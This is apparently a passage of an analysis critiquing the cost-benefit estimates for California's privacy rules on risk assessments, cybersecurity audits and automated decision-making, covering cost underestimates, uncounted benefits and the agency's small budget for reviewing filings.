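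The original comparison also had problems. Behnke and colleagues scaled the benefits by the number of businesses that would do an audit, a risk assessment or both. For the draft they counted all 52,326 businesses, although their cost estimate assumed that only 58% would do a risk assessment. The stricter option covered the same number of businesses, so its estimated benefits were the same, even though thousands more businesses would have had to do both. They acknowledged that the real reduction in risk would be greater but had no data to measure it.

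California counted the benefits of the less strict option differently from those of the draft rules, including only businesses that would need a cybersecurity audit. Yet about 98% as many businesses would have done risk assessments under that option as under the draft. If its benefits had been counted in the same way, the option would have had nearly the same benefits as the draft at a lower cost. The comparison is therefore not a reliable guide to how strict the rules should be.

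### What better decisions would have to be worth

The duties for automated decisions cost $448 million over ten years, and the agency put no dollar value on their benefits. It therefore recorded a saving and no loss when it narrowed the duties, and by the same method it would have recorded a larger saving if it had abolished them.

To cover the cost, the missing benefit would have to be worth about $8,600 a year for each of the 5,233 businesses. If a wrong decision costs $400, as in the invented benefits agency, each business would have to prevent about 21 a year. If it costs $1,200, about seven would be enough.

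For the duties to be worthwhile, a lender that decides 100,000 applications a year and gets 5% wrong would need to prevent 21 of its 5,000 errors. That seems achievable if even a few refused applicants use their explanation to point out a mistake. A landlord who screens 100 applicants a year and makes five mistakes could not prevent 21. The duties are therefore much more likely to be worthwhile for businesses that make many decisions, but the agency's estimate assumes the same number of hours for every business.

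It is uncertain how many errors the duties would prevent. Telling people in advance is useful because they can only contest decisions they know about. But many people don't appeal even when they can, and those who opt out may be judged by someone who makes more mistakes than the software.

### Whether the costs are too low

Businesses have good grounds to argue that the agency underestimated their costs. Although the rules also affect firms elsewhere, Behnke and colleagues included only firms with a physical presence in California, because they considered the others outside the scope of a state assessment. They also counted the equivalent of little more than one risk assessment per business, though some businesses will need several.

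The estimate of 120 hours for a risk assessment also covers only part of the work. Behnke and colleagues write that a complete assessment typically takes several employees months of work. They left most of this out because they think existing laws against unfair business practices require companies to weigh the benefits of using personal information against the harm. For the same reason, they assigned no cost to profitable uses of information that a company would have to give up. But a company that has never written such an analysis has to do all the work now. If each assessment took 480 hours instead of 120, the first-year cost would rise from $207 million to about $826 million.

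The estimate for automated decisions probably omits the cost of appeals too. It consists of a developer's hours, mostly to set up notices and opt-outs, and comes to about $6,150 per business for each later year. If a business spent all of that on human reviews, at the invented agency's $30 each, it could pay for 205. A lender that refuses 100,000 people a year and receives appeals from 1% of them would need 1,000 reviews, which would cost $30,000.

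Some of the agency's assumptions tend to overstate costs. It probably counts too many businesses, and it doesn't lower its estimate of risk assessment costs for those that already do similar assessments under European or Colorado law. These overestimates do not necessarily cancel out the underestimates, because counting too many small firms does not correct an underestimate of what a large lender will spend on appeals.

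### Whether the benefits are too low

People who want stronger privacy protection can argue that the most important benefits were left out of the dollar estimates. Behnke and colleagues list many benefits they couldn't price, including less discrimination in hiring, lending and housing, more control over personal information, and less of the anxiety that follows identity theft. The California Privacy Protection Agency considers the unpriced benefits much more significant than the costs.

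This may be true, but the agency didn't show how those benefits changed when it narrowed the rules. Behnke and colleagues' examples include fewer targeted ads for poor-quality products, avoiding prices based on personal profiles, and fairer software for deciding who stays in jail. The final duties no longer cover advertising or criminal justice, which removes some of these unpriced benefits. In the same revision, the priced benefits rose by $96 billion.

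An agency that doesn't put a dollar value on a benefit can still measure it in other units. For example, it could estimate how many Californians would receive an explanation each year under each version of the rules, how many would appeal and how many would win. Readers could then judge whether the additional protection was worth $2.1 billion.

### Half an analyst for 77,000 filings

Businesses have to file proof that they have done their audits and risk assessments. Behnke and colleagues expected 52,326 filings about risk assessments and 25,167 about cybersecurity audits each year. They budgeted half of one analyst's time, which is 960 hours and $63,000 a year, to receive, review and respond to the filings. Even if the analyst spent all of those hours on them, each filing would get about 45 seconds.

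By contrast, Behnke and colleagues allowed an hour and a half of a lawyer's time for each of an expected 350 complaints, for a total of $66,035 a year. New web forms would cost a one-time $44,625. They stressed that the workload was very uncertain, and the budget doesn't seem to include investigations of businesses that break the rules.

Under the final rules, businesses no longer submit a short version of each risk assessment. They submit only basic information and a sworn statement that they did the assessments. Software could check most of this information for blank fields. But the agency's final budget still lists the short versions and still comes to $129,035 a year, so the agency apparently didn't revise it.

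The agency can learn little from a sworn statement about whether a risk assessment is any good. It can demand the full assessment, which a business must provide within 30 days. If it requested 500 at random and spent four hours on each, it could estimate the share of poor ones to within about 4.4 percentage points. This would take 2,000 hours, slightly more than one full-time analyst's year, and cost roughly $131,000 a year. Businesses will spend nearly 3,700 times as much on complying with the rules in an average year.

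### Preparing for January 2027

The duties for automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. Behnke and colleagues estimate that a business needs about 60 working days to prepare, so one that gives the job to a single developer would have to start by early October 2026. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to complete certain risk assessments, and the agency is phasing in the cybersecurity audits between January 2027 and April 2030.

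Before January, each business must identify which of its software makes decisions without a person's involvement. Some may prefer to have a person review every decision, which would free them from these duties. At $30 per review, this costs more than the estimated $27,342 for complying in the first year once a business makes more than about 900 decisions. Reviewing every decision will mostly appeal to businesses that make few decisions or already employ people to check them.

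The filings will not show whether the rules reduce errors. Businesses must report how many risk assessments they did and the kinds of personal information those covered, but not what they spent, how many people opted out or appealed, or how many decisions a reviewer reversed. Most businesses that offer appeals will probably record the number of appeals and reversals anyway, so requiring them to report both would add little work.
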